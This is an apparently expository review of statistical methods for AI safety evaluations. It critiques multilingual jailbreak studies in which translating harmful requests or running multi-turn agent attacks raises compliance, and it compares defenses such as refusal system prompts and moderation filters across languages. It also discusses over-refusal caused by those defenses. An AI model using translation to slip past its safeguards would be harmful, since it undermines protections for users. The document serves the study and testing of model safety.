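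They also checked whether the agents were simply less competent in some languages, which could hide a weakness in safety. On harmless tasks given as single requests, each model scored similarly across languages (74 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Next). But judging from the conversations, competence seems to have affected the Telugu result. Qwen3-Next often made tool calls that raised its AgentHarm Score without producing what the attacker wanted, so the judge did not record a success. Its AgentHarm Score was 74 percent in Telugu and 73 percent in English. The low hazard ratio is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-Next is safer in Telugu.

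Even that comparison of scores isn't quite fair. STING stops at the first success and reports the best AgentHarm Score among the strategies it ran. When attacks take longer to succeed, STING runs more strategies and so has more chances to record a high score.

A bigger concern is that Qwen3-Next served as the attacker, both judges and one of the targets. If it writes worse messages in Telugu, attacks in Telugu will take longer even if the targets are equally vulnerable in both languages. When it judges its own responses, its verdicts may also repeat the mistakes in them. Replacing the attacker and judges with a smaller Qwen model changed the AgentHarm Scores by less than 3 points. But the new model came from the same family, and the AgentHarm Score uses fixed checks, so the score would not directly reveal errors in the judge's verdicts. Repeating the hazard-ratio analysis with an attacker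 and judges from another company would be a stronger test.

Human annotators validated the judges. The task-completion judge had a precision of 0.99, meaning 99 percent of the successes it recorded were real, and it found 94 percent of the real successes. These figures come from 260 samples across seven languages, or about 37 per language. That is enough to show that the judge works well on average, but not that it has the same error rates in English and Telugu.

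Talokar and colleagues also counted a prompt as broken if an attack worked in any of the seven languages. This raised the attack success rate on GPT-5.1 from 44 percent in English to 77 percent. They interpret the increase as the added risk from attackers who switch languages. However, the combined rate is based on up to 70 strategies per prompt, compared with ten for English alone. Without a test of 70 strategies in English, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the languages.

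### Reasoning and defenses in STING

Talokar and colleagues tested Qwen3-Next in English, Ukrainian and Telugu, comparing the Instruct version, which answers directly, with the Thinking version, which reasons first. They describe the Thinking version as consistently safer, based on its lower AgentHarm Scores.

| | AgentHarm Score, Instruct | AgentHarm Score, Thinking | Attack success rate, Instruct | Attack success rate, Thinking |
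|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.8% | 65.2% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Ukrainian | 75.1% | 64.2% | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| Telugu | 74.4% | 65.1% | 80.2% | 74.4% |

In English, the attack success rate was slightly higher with reasoning, so the conclusion depends on the measure. The two versions also had different training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training.

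GPT-5.1 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with no, medium or high reasoning effort. Its AgentHarm Scores in English were 34.1, 30.3 and 31.5 percent at those settings. Medium effort also had the lowest score in Ukrainian and Telugu, and Talokar and colleagues conclude that too much reasoning can reduce safety. But the scores for medium and high effort differed by only 1 to 3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 5 points. A paired analysis of the same prompts might settle whether the differences are real.

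The number of strategies may also have differed between reasoning settings. Talokar and colleagues label these GPT-5.1 results as using five strategies, but the scores without reasoning match their main results with ten. With five strategies, GPT-5.1 scored 29.7 percent in English without reasoning. If the medium and high settings used only five, reasoning made no difference in English, and the apparent benefit came from the attacker having half as many strategies.

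The study tested three defenses on Qwen3-Next, with five strategies per prompt. A system prompt telling the agent to refuse when a conversation reveals a harmful plan lowered the AgentHarm Score by 33 to 41 percent, depending on the language. OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to both sides of the conversation, lowered it by 12.5 percent in English but only 2.4 percent in Telugu. Meta's Prompt Guard, a classifier that screens the user's messages, never lowered it by more than 4 percent. The system prompt also lowered the score more than Prompt Guard did on two other models, by 14 to 26 percent on GPT-5.1 and 41 to 47 percent on Gemini 3 Flash.

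The system prompt lowered Qwen3-Next's score on harmless tasks by about 6 percent, which suggests modest over-refusal. But the harmless tasks were single requests, while the attacks were conversations of up to ten turns. An instruction to look for harmful plans across a conversation has more chances to cause false alarms in a long one, so ordinary users could face more over-refusal than this score suggests.

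## Many comparisons, flexible analysis and claims of no difference

Talokar and colleagues compared six languages with English on each of three models, and five of the 18 intervals for the hazard ratio excluded 1. Some of these five results may be due to chance, because a 95 percent interval misses the true value 5 percent of the time. If language made no difference and the 18 tests were independent, at least one interval would exclude 1 with probability 1 − 0.95^18, or 60 percent.

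### Correcting for the number of tests

A tester can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a whole set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that the tester reports as findings. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, define it as the average of

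V / max(R, 1),

where R is the number of reported findings and V is the number of those that are false. A false discovery rate of 5 percent would allow about five false results among 100 findings. A family-wise error rate of 5 percent would mean a 95 percent chance of having none.

Sture Holm published a method in 1979 that keeps the family-wise error rate of m tests at or below α, which is usually 0.05:

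1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it count as findings.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's method, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values in the same way.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold. The k smallest p-values all count as findings, even if some of them are above their own thresholds.

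Both methods need p-values, which a reader can calculate from a published confidence interval. A hazard ratio's interval is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so for an interval from L to U, the estimated log hazard ratio is (ln L + ln U)/2 and its standard error is (ln U − ln L)/3.92. For Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash, the interval from 1.18 to 2.08 gives an estimate of (0.166 + 0.732)/2 = 0.449 and a standard error of 0.567/3.92 = 0.145. Their ratio is 3.1, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0019.

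The table applies both methods to the 18 comparisons and lists the five smallest p-values. The other 13 are all above 0.06. The re-analysis is this report's own and uses only the intervals that Talokar and colleagues published.

| | Hazard ratio | p | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Qwen3-Next | 0.57 | 0.00002 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Urdu, Gemini 3 Flash | 1.57 | 0.0019 | 0.0029 | 0.0056 |
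| Ukrainian, Gemini 3 Flash | 1.41 | 0.0049 | 0.0031 | 0.0083 |
| French, Gemini 3 Flash | 1.31 | 0.022 | 0.0033 | 0.0111 |
| Hindi, Qwen3-Next | 0.78 | 0.033 | 0.0036 | 0.0139 |

Holm's method keeps two results, Telugu on Qwen3-Next and Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash. It stops at Ukrainian, because its p-value of 0.0049 is above 0.05/16 = 0.0031. The Benjamini-Hochberg method also keeps Ukrainian, because 0.0049 is below 3 × 0.05/18 = 0.0083. Neither method keeps French or Hindi.

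The comparisons are not independent, because all six languages on a model are compared with the same English results. If English attacks on Gemini 3 Flash happened to go badly, all six of its hazard ratios would rise. Holm's guarantee holds however the tests are related, while the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

Neither method corrects for a standard error that is too small. If the four wordings of each behavior added no independent information, the standard errors would double, the p-value for Telugu would rise from 0.00002 to 0.034, and none of the 18 results would remain significant after either correction.

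### Which tests belong together

The number of tests, m, depends on which tests the researchers group into a family. If Talokar and colleagues had treated each model's six languages as a separate family, Holm's method would have kept three results and the Benjamini-Hochberg method four. If they had compared all seven languages with one another instead of only with English, they would have had 21 tests per model and 63 in total.

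A sensible family contains every test that could have supported the claim, including any that the tester ran but left out of the paper. Any of the 18 comparisons could have supported the claim that "language affects the safety of these models", so all 18 belong together. A company that uses only GPT-5.1 has six relevant tests. Tests of a different claim, such as whether a defense works, can form their own family. The tester should choose the family before seeing the results, because it is easy to justify one afterward in which a favorite result remains significant after correction.

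### Significant in one model but not in another

French attacks succeeded significantly sooner than English ones on Gemini 3 Flash (1.04 to 1.64) but not on Qwen3-Next (0.95 to 1.44). This doesn't mean that French affects the two models differently. The estimated hazard ratios are 1.31 and 1.17, and the way to compare them is to test the difference between their logarithms:

z = (0.267 − 0.157) / √(0.116² + 0.106²) = 0.70.

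The p-value is 0.48, so there is no real evidence of a difference between the models. The formula treats the two estimates as independent. For Telugu, the same calculation for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Next gives a p-value of 0.0005, which is good evidence that the language effect differs between them if the original standard errors are right.

Significance also depends on how much information each model provides. The estimated hazard ratio for Hindi on GPT-5.1 is 1.38, larger than the ratio for French on Gemini 3 Flash, but its interval includes 1. This is partly because attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded less often, which leaves fewer failures to compare.

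### Showing that a difference is small

Talokar and colleagues correctly write that GPT-5.1 shows no clear differences between languages, but this is not evidence that it is equally safe in all of them. The interval for Hindi runs from 0.98 to 1.95, so the hazard in Hindi could be almost double the hazard in English.

A claim of no difference needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, Δ, below which a difference would be too small to matter. The usual procedure is then to run two one-sided tests (TOST), one of the hypothesis that the true difference is −Δ or lower and the other of the hypothesis that it is +Δ or higher. A tester who rejects both at the 5 percent level can call the conditions equivalent within Δ. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because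 each test leaves 5 percent on one side.

If a hazard ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as no meaningful difference, the data don't establish equivalence for any of GPT-5.1's six languages. Even for Chinese, whose estimated ratio is almost exactly 1, the 90 percent interval runs from about 0.77 to 1.31, beyond both limits. Small tests almost never establish equivalence. In the earlier example, all 30 prompts received the same verdict under both conditions, yet the 95 percent interval extended 8.7 points either side of zero.

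The margin matters as much as the data. A difference of 2 percentage points may be negligible when a model fails 30 percent of the time, but when it fails 2 percent of the time, a margin that size would allow the failure rate to double.

### Six models in three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used equivalence tests to study whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly or gives it tools. Gringras preregistered the study, publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

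The study compared a single direct call with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, looking for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may revise its answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

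Six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick) answered the same 2,617 questions under all four conditions. The questions came from four sources. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third set measures sycophancy, meaning whether a model agrees with a user's opinions to please them. The fourth, which Gringras made by combining XSTest and OR-Bench, measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. After exclusions, 60,112 responses remained. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy responses that had come from an older Gemini model by mistake.

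Across all questions, 75.9 percent of direct answers were safe. The table gives each scaffold's change from that baseline, in percentage points. Bold marks effects that are equivalent to zero within 2 points, the margin Gringras preregistered.

| | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | **−0.8** | **−0.8** | −7.3 |
| BBQ | **−0.2** | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | **+0.6** | +4.1 | −19.4 |
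| Sycophancy | **+0.3** | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | **−0.5** | +6.7 |

In the first row, the effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are both statistically significant (Holm-corrected p = 0.017 for each) and equivalent to zero within the 2-point margin. These results are compatible because the 90 percent intervals, −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent scaffold, exclude both zero and a loss of 2 points. Neither scaffold would have passed the equivalence test with a margin of 1 point.

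However, the multi-agent scaffold's overall equivalence is misleading, because a loss on BBQ nearly cancels gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. A different mix of questions would have given a different result. Only four of the 12 effects on individual benchmarks are equivalent to zero.

The multi-agent scaffold may score lower on BBQ because its critic makes the models too cautious, rather than less safe in the ordinary sense. When the passage did not contain the answer, the scaffold raised the share of correct "unknown" responses from 96.8 to 98.6 percent. When the passage did contain it, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that telling models to check aggressively for bias made them answer "unknown" more often even when the passage contained the answer.

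Averages over models hide even larger differences. Map-reduce had almost no overall effect on sycophancy, but the share of responses that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent for Llama 4. Gringras tested directly whether the scaffold's effect depends on the model, instead of comparing which models had significant effects, and found overwhelming evidence that it does.

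Gringras also reports that the scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variance in outcomes and the benchmark 15.1 percent. The scaffold's share can be small even if scaffolds matter, because opposite effects cancel out in it. The benchmark's share mostly reflects that some sets of questions are harder than others.

### Answer format and map-reduce

The 7.3-point loss under map-reduce is well established for these questions, but map-reduce changes more than one thing at once. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and splitting them into parts usually removes the answer options. Gringras recorded what the model received when it answered the parts, and the options appeared in only 8 of 423 calls. They returned in the last step, when the model chose a final answer.

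To see how much the format of a question matters, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57 to 42 percent in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75 to 60 percent in open-ended answers. These gaps of about 5 to 20 points reflect a change in scoring as well as format, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes them to the whole measurement procedure, not to the models' underlying safety.

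A more direct test, on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, included the options in every call. This recovered 40 to 91 percent of the map-reduce loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. Losing the options therefore seems to explain much of the loss on these questions, though the restored version also included an instruction to consider the options, which may itself have helped.

### Trying every reasonable analysis

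Gringras could have made many choices differently, such as how to treat answers that the program could not read. Under ReAct, Gemini 3 Pro loses 1.6 points if these answers are counted as unsafe and gains 0.6 if they are dropped. A researcher who tried both and reported the more interesting result would be p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it produces the desired result.

A specification curve makes such choices visible. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination and plots the estimates in order of size. Gringras's main curve had 18 combinations, from three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe response in all 18, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73. The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15 combinations,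 and ReAct did in 12.

A broader exploratory curve varied nine choices on five models, giving 384 combinations. Map-reduce still significantly reduced safety in 91 percent of the combinations that included it. But the multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in about three quarters of the combinations, whereas the main analysis had found a small loss. The direction of that effect is therefore uncertain, even though its p-value in the main analysis was below 0.05.

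The scoring rule can matter more than any of these choices. An earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule to detect refusals, which departed from the preregistered plan. When Gringras rescored the responses with the planned judge, four of five exploratory findings changed substantially. In one, the effect on DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests changed from a drop of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6. The estimated rate at which the scaffolds' intermediate calls leaked information fell from 39.3 to 4.4 percent.

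The combinations in a specification curve use mostly the same data, so 18 significant results are not 18 independent confirmations. The curve also does not reveal an error that every combination shares. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, Gringras's program sometimes read the word "I" at the start of a response as answer option I. This error widened the gap between two products from 15 points to 48. The specification curve did not show the error, and Gringras found it by reading the raw responses.

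### A tested model that helped build the test

Gringras discloses an unusual conflict of interest. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, was also the main tool used to build the evaluation software. Opus could have an advantage if the prompts or the rules for reading answers suited its style.

The way a program extracts answers from responses can have a large effect on measured accuracy. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before answering, so Gringras's program takes the last valid answer in a response instead of the first. This raised Llama 4's measured accuracy in one BBQ test from 76.7 to 93.0 percent but made little difference for the other models.

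Without Opus, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains highly significant, while the small effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer significant. The other five models still ran on software that Opus had helped write, however. Opus had the largest overall loss under map-reduce, 15.5 points, which is some evidence that the software didn't simply favor it. But that loss is little help in judging whether an advantage raised Opus's high score on direct calls, where a hidden advantage would be hardest to notice. Gringras recommends that an independent team repeat the study with software built using a different model.

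### Preregistration when the model is already available

Because Gringras preregistered the study, readers can see where it departed from the plan. The paper lists nine departures, some of which Gringras later reversed. Gringras replaced the planned mixed-effects model with an ordinary logistic regression using clustered standard errors, and a configuration error halved the length limit for scaffolded responses. Gringras also added the sycophancy questions after discovering that the original ones tested factual knowledge about AI. The plan also recorded predictions that turned out to be wrong, such as that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA.

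In medicine, preregistration works largely because the data do not exist when the plan is registered. But a researcher testing a released language model can run the whole experiment first, keep the prompt that gave the best result and then register that prompt as the plan. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that such experiments combine two risks: there are many defensible ways to run them, as in psychology, and each attempt takes only seconds and costs pennies.

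Vaccaro demonstrated the problem by measuring anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from low costs. They wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published experiment repeats only the version the researcher chose to report, and doesn't reveal how many other versions failed.

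Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers would report the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings and the rules for handling refusals. They would also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They could lie about this, but a false statement on a public record is riskier than leaving the information out. When no single version of the experiment is obviously right, Vaccaro suggests preregistering a set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results. For a comparison of languages, researchers could name five translations of each prompt in advance and report the results for all five.

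*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a plan that does not depend on the researcher's honesty. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, registers it with a precise definition of which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterward. Because that model doesn't exist yet when the experiment is registered, the researcher can't tune the prompt to it. Among the releases studied, the median wait would have been about ten days.

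The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, although neither day tended to be lower. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a "hack" whenever the results crossed a fixed threshold in the desired direction. In the first task, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the second. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven failed, though all seven involved the same pair of models.

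Chance probably explains part of this. In the diary task, a hack required at least 53 of 100 answers to favor the later day, and coin flips would reach that threshold 31 percent of the time. If every hack were due to chance alone, about 69 percent would fail on the next model, which is close to the observed 73 percent. The proposal still protects against lucky results, but collecting fresh data on the same model might protect against them about as well.

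Waiting for the next model also changes the estimand. Thomas and colleagues have in mind researchers who use a model as an instrument, for instance to label diaries, and who don't care much which model it is. But a test of GPT-5.1's successor cannot confirm or refute a claim that GPT-5.1 is less safe in Hindi. For such a claim, it is better to test the same model on unseen prompts, which someone outside the team could write or select after the registration.

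Automated searches for bad behavior raise a further problem because nobody knows in advance how many hypotheses they will test. Madras and colleagues studied systems in which one model proposes patterns in another model's behavior and tests them. Without correction, 40 to 95 percent of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

Their solution replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect, so a large one is evidence of an effect. It works like the winnings from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis of no effect. A tester can multiply e-values from successive rounds of testing, which makes them convenient when a search returns to the same pattern several times. The e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least

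K / (kα),

where K is the number of hypotheses, and reports the top k. With 20 hypotheses and α = 0.1, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, while five findings need only 40 each. The guarantee holds however the tests are related.

This correction lowered the false discovery rate to about the 10 percent target, but it also cut the number of true discoveries by 36 percent on average. Part of this loss comes from having to set K in advance, since a cautious guess raises every threshold. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. DISCO requires that the search receive only a rough measure of the strength of the evidence for each pattern, and that it stop testing a pattern once that pattern reaches a preset limit. In their experiments, DISCO found more true patterns than the methods that fixed K beforehand, while keeping the false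 discovery rate below 10 percent.

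## Comparing languages: what a translated prompt changes

In 2023, two studies found that translating a harmful request could get a model to comply with something it refused in English. Yong, Menghini and Bach put 520 requests through Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4, which complied with fewer than 1 percent in English and 53 percent in Zulu. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in English and nine other languages. Harmful responses were about three times as common in low-resource languages (those with little training text) as in high-resource ones. The usual explanation was that safety training concentrates on English.

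In the best-known figure from this work, 79 percent for GPT-4, a request counts as a success if it worked in any of several low-resource languages. The attacker therefore had more attempts than in English, though that can't explain the rise to 53 percent when only Zulu was used.

### Mixed results since 2023

A later study, *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also found that attack success rose sharply in Indic languages on three large models. But in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which compared 200 English requests with versions in up to 60 languages, the direction of the effect depended on the model. With translation, compliance rose from 0 to 13.7 percent for Olmo 3.1, fell from 13.0 to 5.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and stayed near 0.5 percent for Qwen3.5. The translated versions also contained substitute details and paraphrases,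 so Llama's drop may come partly from the rewording. The same procedure produced reworded English prompts, which would be a better baseline than the originals.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of models from five companies, and 22 of these failed most often in English. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same model at four sampling settings counts as four configurations, and 16 of the 22 were versions of Grok. Still, Grok clearly failed more often in English than in Bengali, giving harmful responses to 22.0 percent of prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompt explained little of this gap.

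Simple translation also seems to work less well as a jailbreak than it did. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent single MultiJail prompts to seven models in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek complied with more than 10 percent in any language. Their comparison with the 83 percent that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Swahili exaggerates the improvement. That figure comes from a test that attached a malicious instruction to every prompt, which produced rates of around 80 percent across languages. Marx and Dunaiski also used only the 47 best-translated prompts, too few to rule out a moderate language effect.

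### What changes along with the language

A Bengali translation of an English prompt may be vaguer or less natural than the original, and it usually takes more tokens. The model may understand it less well, answer in a different language or write a clumsier answer. The model has also probably had less safety training in Bengali. Each of these differences may distort the comparison or be part of the effect being measured, depending on the claim.

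| What changes | "Bengali speakers are less protected" | "Translating a request helps an attacker" | "Safety training works less well in Bengali" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation loses meaning or sounds unnatural | Distorts | Part of the effect | Distorts |
| Prompt takes more tokens | Part of the effect | Part of the effect | Distorts |
| Tester's length limit cuts off more answers | Distorts | Distorts | Distorts |
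| Model understands less or writes worse | Part of the effect | Part of the effect | Distorts |
| Model has had less safety training | Part of the effect | Part of the effect | The effect itself |

Bengali speakers write their own prompts, so a translator's mistakes don't show how well the model protects them. Because translation causes these mistakes, they are part of a bundled condition and not strictly a confounder, but they bias the comparison in the same way. The model's poor comprehension of Bengali, however, also affects the prompts Bengali speakers write. A model that misunderstands a harmful request really is less dangerous to them, at least until a better model understands it.

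Logs of real conversations have a true confounder, the user's country, which influences both the language people write in and what they ask about.

A limit on response length can affect some languages more than others, which is easy to overlook. *IndicSafe* capped every response at 200 tokens across 12 languages with different scripts. If a language needs more tokens per word, the cap cuts its answers off sooner, perhaps before they become harmful. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens truncated 10 percent of one model's responses, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between language combinations. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens almost eliminated truncation.

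### Comparing a translation with a neutral edit

A tester can change a variable in a prompt, such as its language, only by changing the text, and many different texts can express the same change. Causal inference normally assumes that all versions of a condition have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. If two Bengali translations of a request get different responses, the assumption fails, and "the effect of Bengali" has no single value until the tester specifies the translation.

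Yang and colleagues describe three remedies. A tester can define the condition more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across many versions, or estimate an average over versions. They take the last route and compare the edit of interest with a neutral one, such as a paraphrase. For prompt i, they calculate

Δ_i = d(original, targeted edit) − d(original, neutral edit),

where d measures how much the model's output changes. If the average Δ is clearly above zero, the targeted edit does more than rewording does.

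The neutral edit should change about as much of the prompt as the targeted edit does. On one medical question, Yang and colleagues found that 6 percent of answers changed when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the tokens, and 14 percent changed when it altered 60 percent. With paraphrases matched in size to the targeted edits, only 5 of 120 tests of gender and writing style in medical prompts remained significant.

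Repeatedly sampling the same prompt is not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing it. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the change was larger than the model's own randomness would produce, but 12 of those 14 changes could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. Comparing against paraphrases can detect a strong effect. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer 84 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But most of the tests used only 100 patient descriptions, so they could miss a small effect.

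Translation changes nearly every token, so it has no obvious neutral counterpart, and Yang and colleagues did not study it. One candidate is the same prompt translated into Bengali and back into English. Suppose a model complies with 10 percent of the original English prompts, 16 percent of the round-trip English prompts and 25 percent of the Bengali ones. Changes in wording that survive the return to English would then account for 6 points of the 15-point gap between the original English and the Bengali. The split is approximate, because translating back into English can repair some errors and add others.

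A neutral baseline matters most when a study counts how often verdicts change. *IndicSafe* reports that all 12 versions of a prompt received the same safety label only 12.8 percent of the time. Even if language had no effect and each version independently had an 84 percent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would still agree only about 12 percent of the time. Twelve English paraphrases of each prompt would show how much of the disagreement is specific to language.

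Random changes of verdict in both directions largely cancel out in an average compliance rate, so they are less likely to explain a consistent gap between languages. Rewording can still shift the average if it weakens attacks whose wording was tuned in English.

### Translating only the harmful part

Zhou and colleagues translated parts of each harmful prompt independently to examine their effects separately. They divided the prompt into a request, such as "write a script," and an operation, the harmful act that the script should perform. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine combinations, while the connecting words stayed in English. Four models answered each prompt once.

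In the main comparison, only the request is translated in one condition and only the harmful act in the other. Both conditions mix the same two languages and contain one translated part, so mixing languages alone cannot explain a difference between them. The table shows the percentage of 190 prompts that produced unsafe compliance in the Spanish versions.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | Mistral Small 4 |
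|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts in English | 3.2 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| Only the request in Spanish | 3.7 | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| Only the harmful act in Spanish | 9.6 | 10.0 | 22.6 |
| Both parts in Spanish | 10.1 | 8.9 | 21.6 |

For these three models, translating only the harmful act had about as much effect as translating both the act and the request. The fourth model, GPT-5.4-mini, almost never complied. The pattern was less consistent in Chinese. Mistral complied with 18.9 percent of prompts when only the request was in Chinese and 19.5 percent when only the harmful act was.

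Zhou and colleagues chose refusal as their primary outcome because judges in the pilot had agreed on it more often than on unsafe compliance. In both Spanish and Chinese, Gemini refused 5.3 points more often when the request was translated than when the harmful act was translated. DeepSeek's difference was also 5.3 points in Spanish, but −0.5 in Chinese. None of these four differences was statistically significant after Holm's correction. Mistral's Spanish difference was much larger, at 13.7 points (95 percent interval, 8.4 to 18.9), and remained significant after a correction covering 12 tests on all four models. But Zhou and colleagues added Mistral after seeing the first results, so they call that finding exploratory.

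These models may recognize harm less reliably in Spanish, but the difference could also come from how much text was translated. The harmful act is longer than the request, averaging 14 characters against 6 in the Chinese translations, so translating it changes more of the prompt. Comparing parts of equal length would help separate these explanations.

Selection also limits the result. Automatic checks on the translated prompts and disagreements about where the parts began and ended reduced the 300 sampled behaviors to 190. This removed all 45 copyright requests and 17 of the 20 requests about chemical and biological harm. The study also can't test the original claim about low-resource languages, because Spanish and Chinese are both high-resource.

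### Poor answers that look like refusals

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts in ten African languages with the same prompts in English. The paper calls the African-language versions "native", but they began as English text. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, with two harmless and two harmful prompts for each. Google's translation service then translated them, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. Both versions of a prompt therefore have the same African setting, which would not be true if the comparison used ordinary American prompts for the English side.

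GPT-5.6 Sol gave each model two scores from 0 to 100, one for how appropriately it handled the risk in a request and one for how good its language was. The table shows the scores for five of the ten models.

| | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
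| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

Every model scored lower on safety in the African languages, by 2 to 44 points. Models that lost more language quality usually lost more safety too, with a correlation of 0.87 across all ten models. Part of this correlation may come from the judge, which gave both scores and may have marked clumsy answers down on safety. The judge and the best-scoring model also come from the same company.

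Azime and colleagues found many cases of what they call "incidental non-assistance," in which a model fails to help with a harmful request only because its answer is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. A study that counts these answers as refusals will make the model look safer in African languages than it is. If a later version of the model writes better Yoruba but is no better at recognizing harm, its compliance rate could rise.

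Other scoring rules have the opposite flaw. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) counts any response that its classifier does not label a refusal as a successful attack, which could include garbled responses. The translation attack in Nguyen and colleagues' study scored 96.0 percent under a rule of this kind but 2.7 percent under a stricter judge. A study comparing languages therefore needs a separate category for answers that are neither refusals nor helpful.

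### How much translation quality matters

Zhang and colleagues separated several influences on safety with an item response model, a relative of the mixed-effects models described earlier that educational testers use to compare exam questions. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability. θ_j is the model's general safety, and δ_jL is how much that changes in language L. β_i is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ_L is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and τ_iL is what it adds to this one. α_i measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

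Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ. Its total influence could be larger, because the damage from translating every Javanese prompt equally badly would appear in γ, not τ. Individual errors can also matter a great deal. Native speakers who rated 945 translated MultiJail prompts found notable problems or worse in 11 percent, including one in which a request about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming it.

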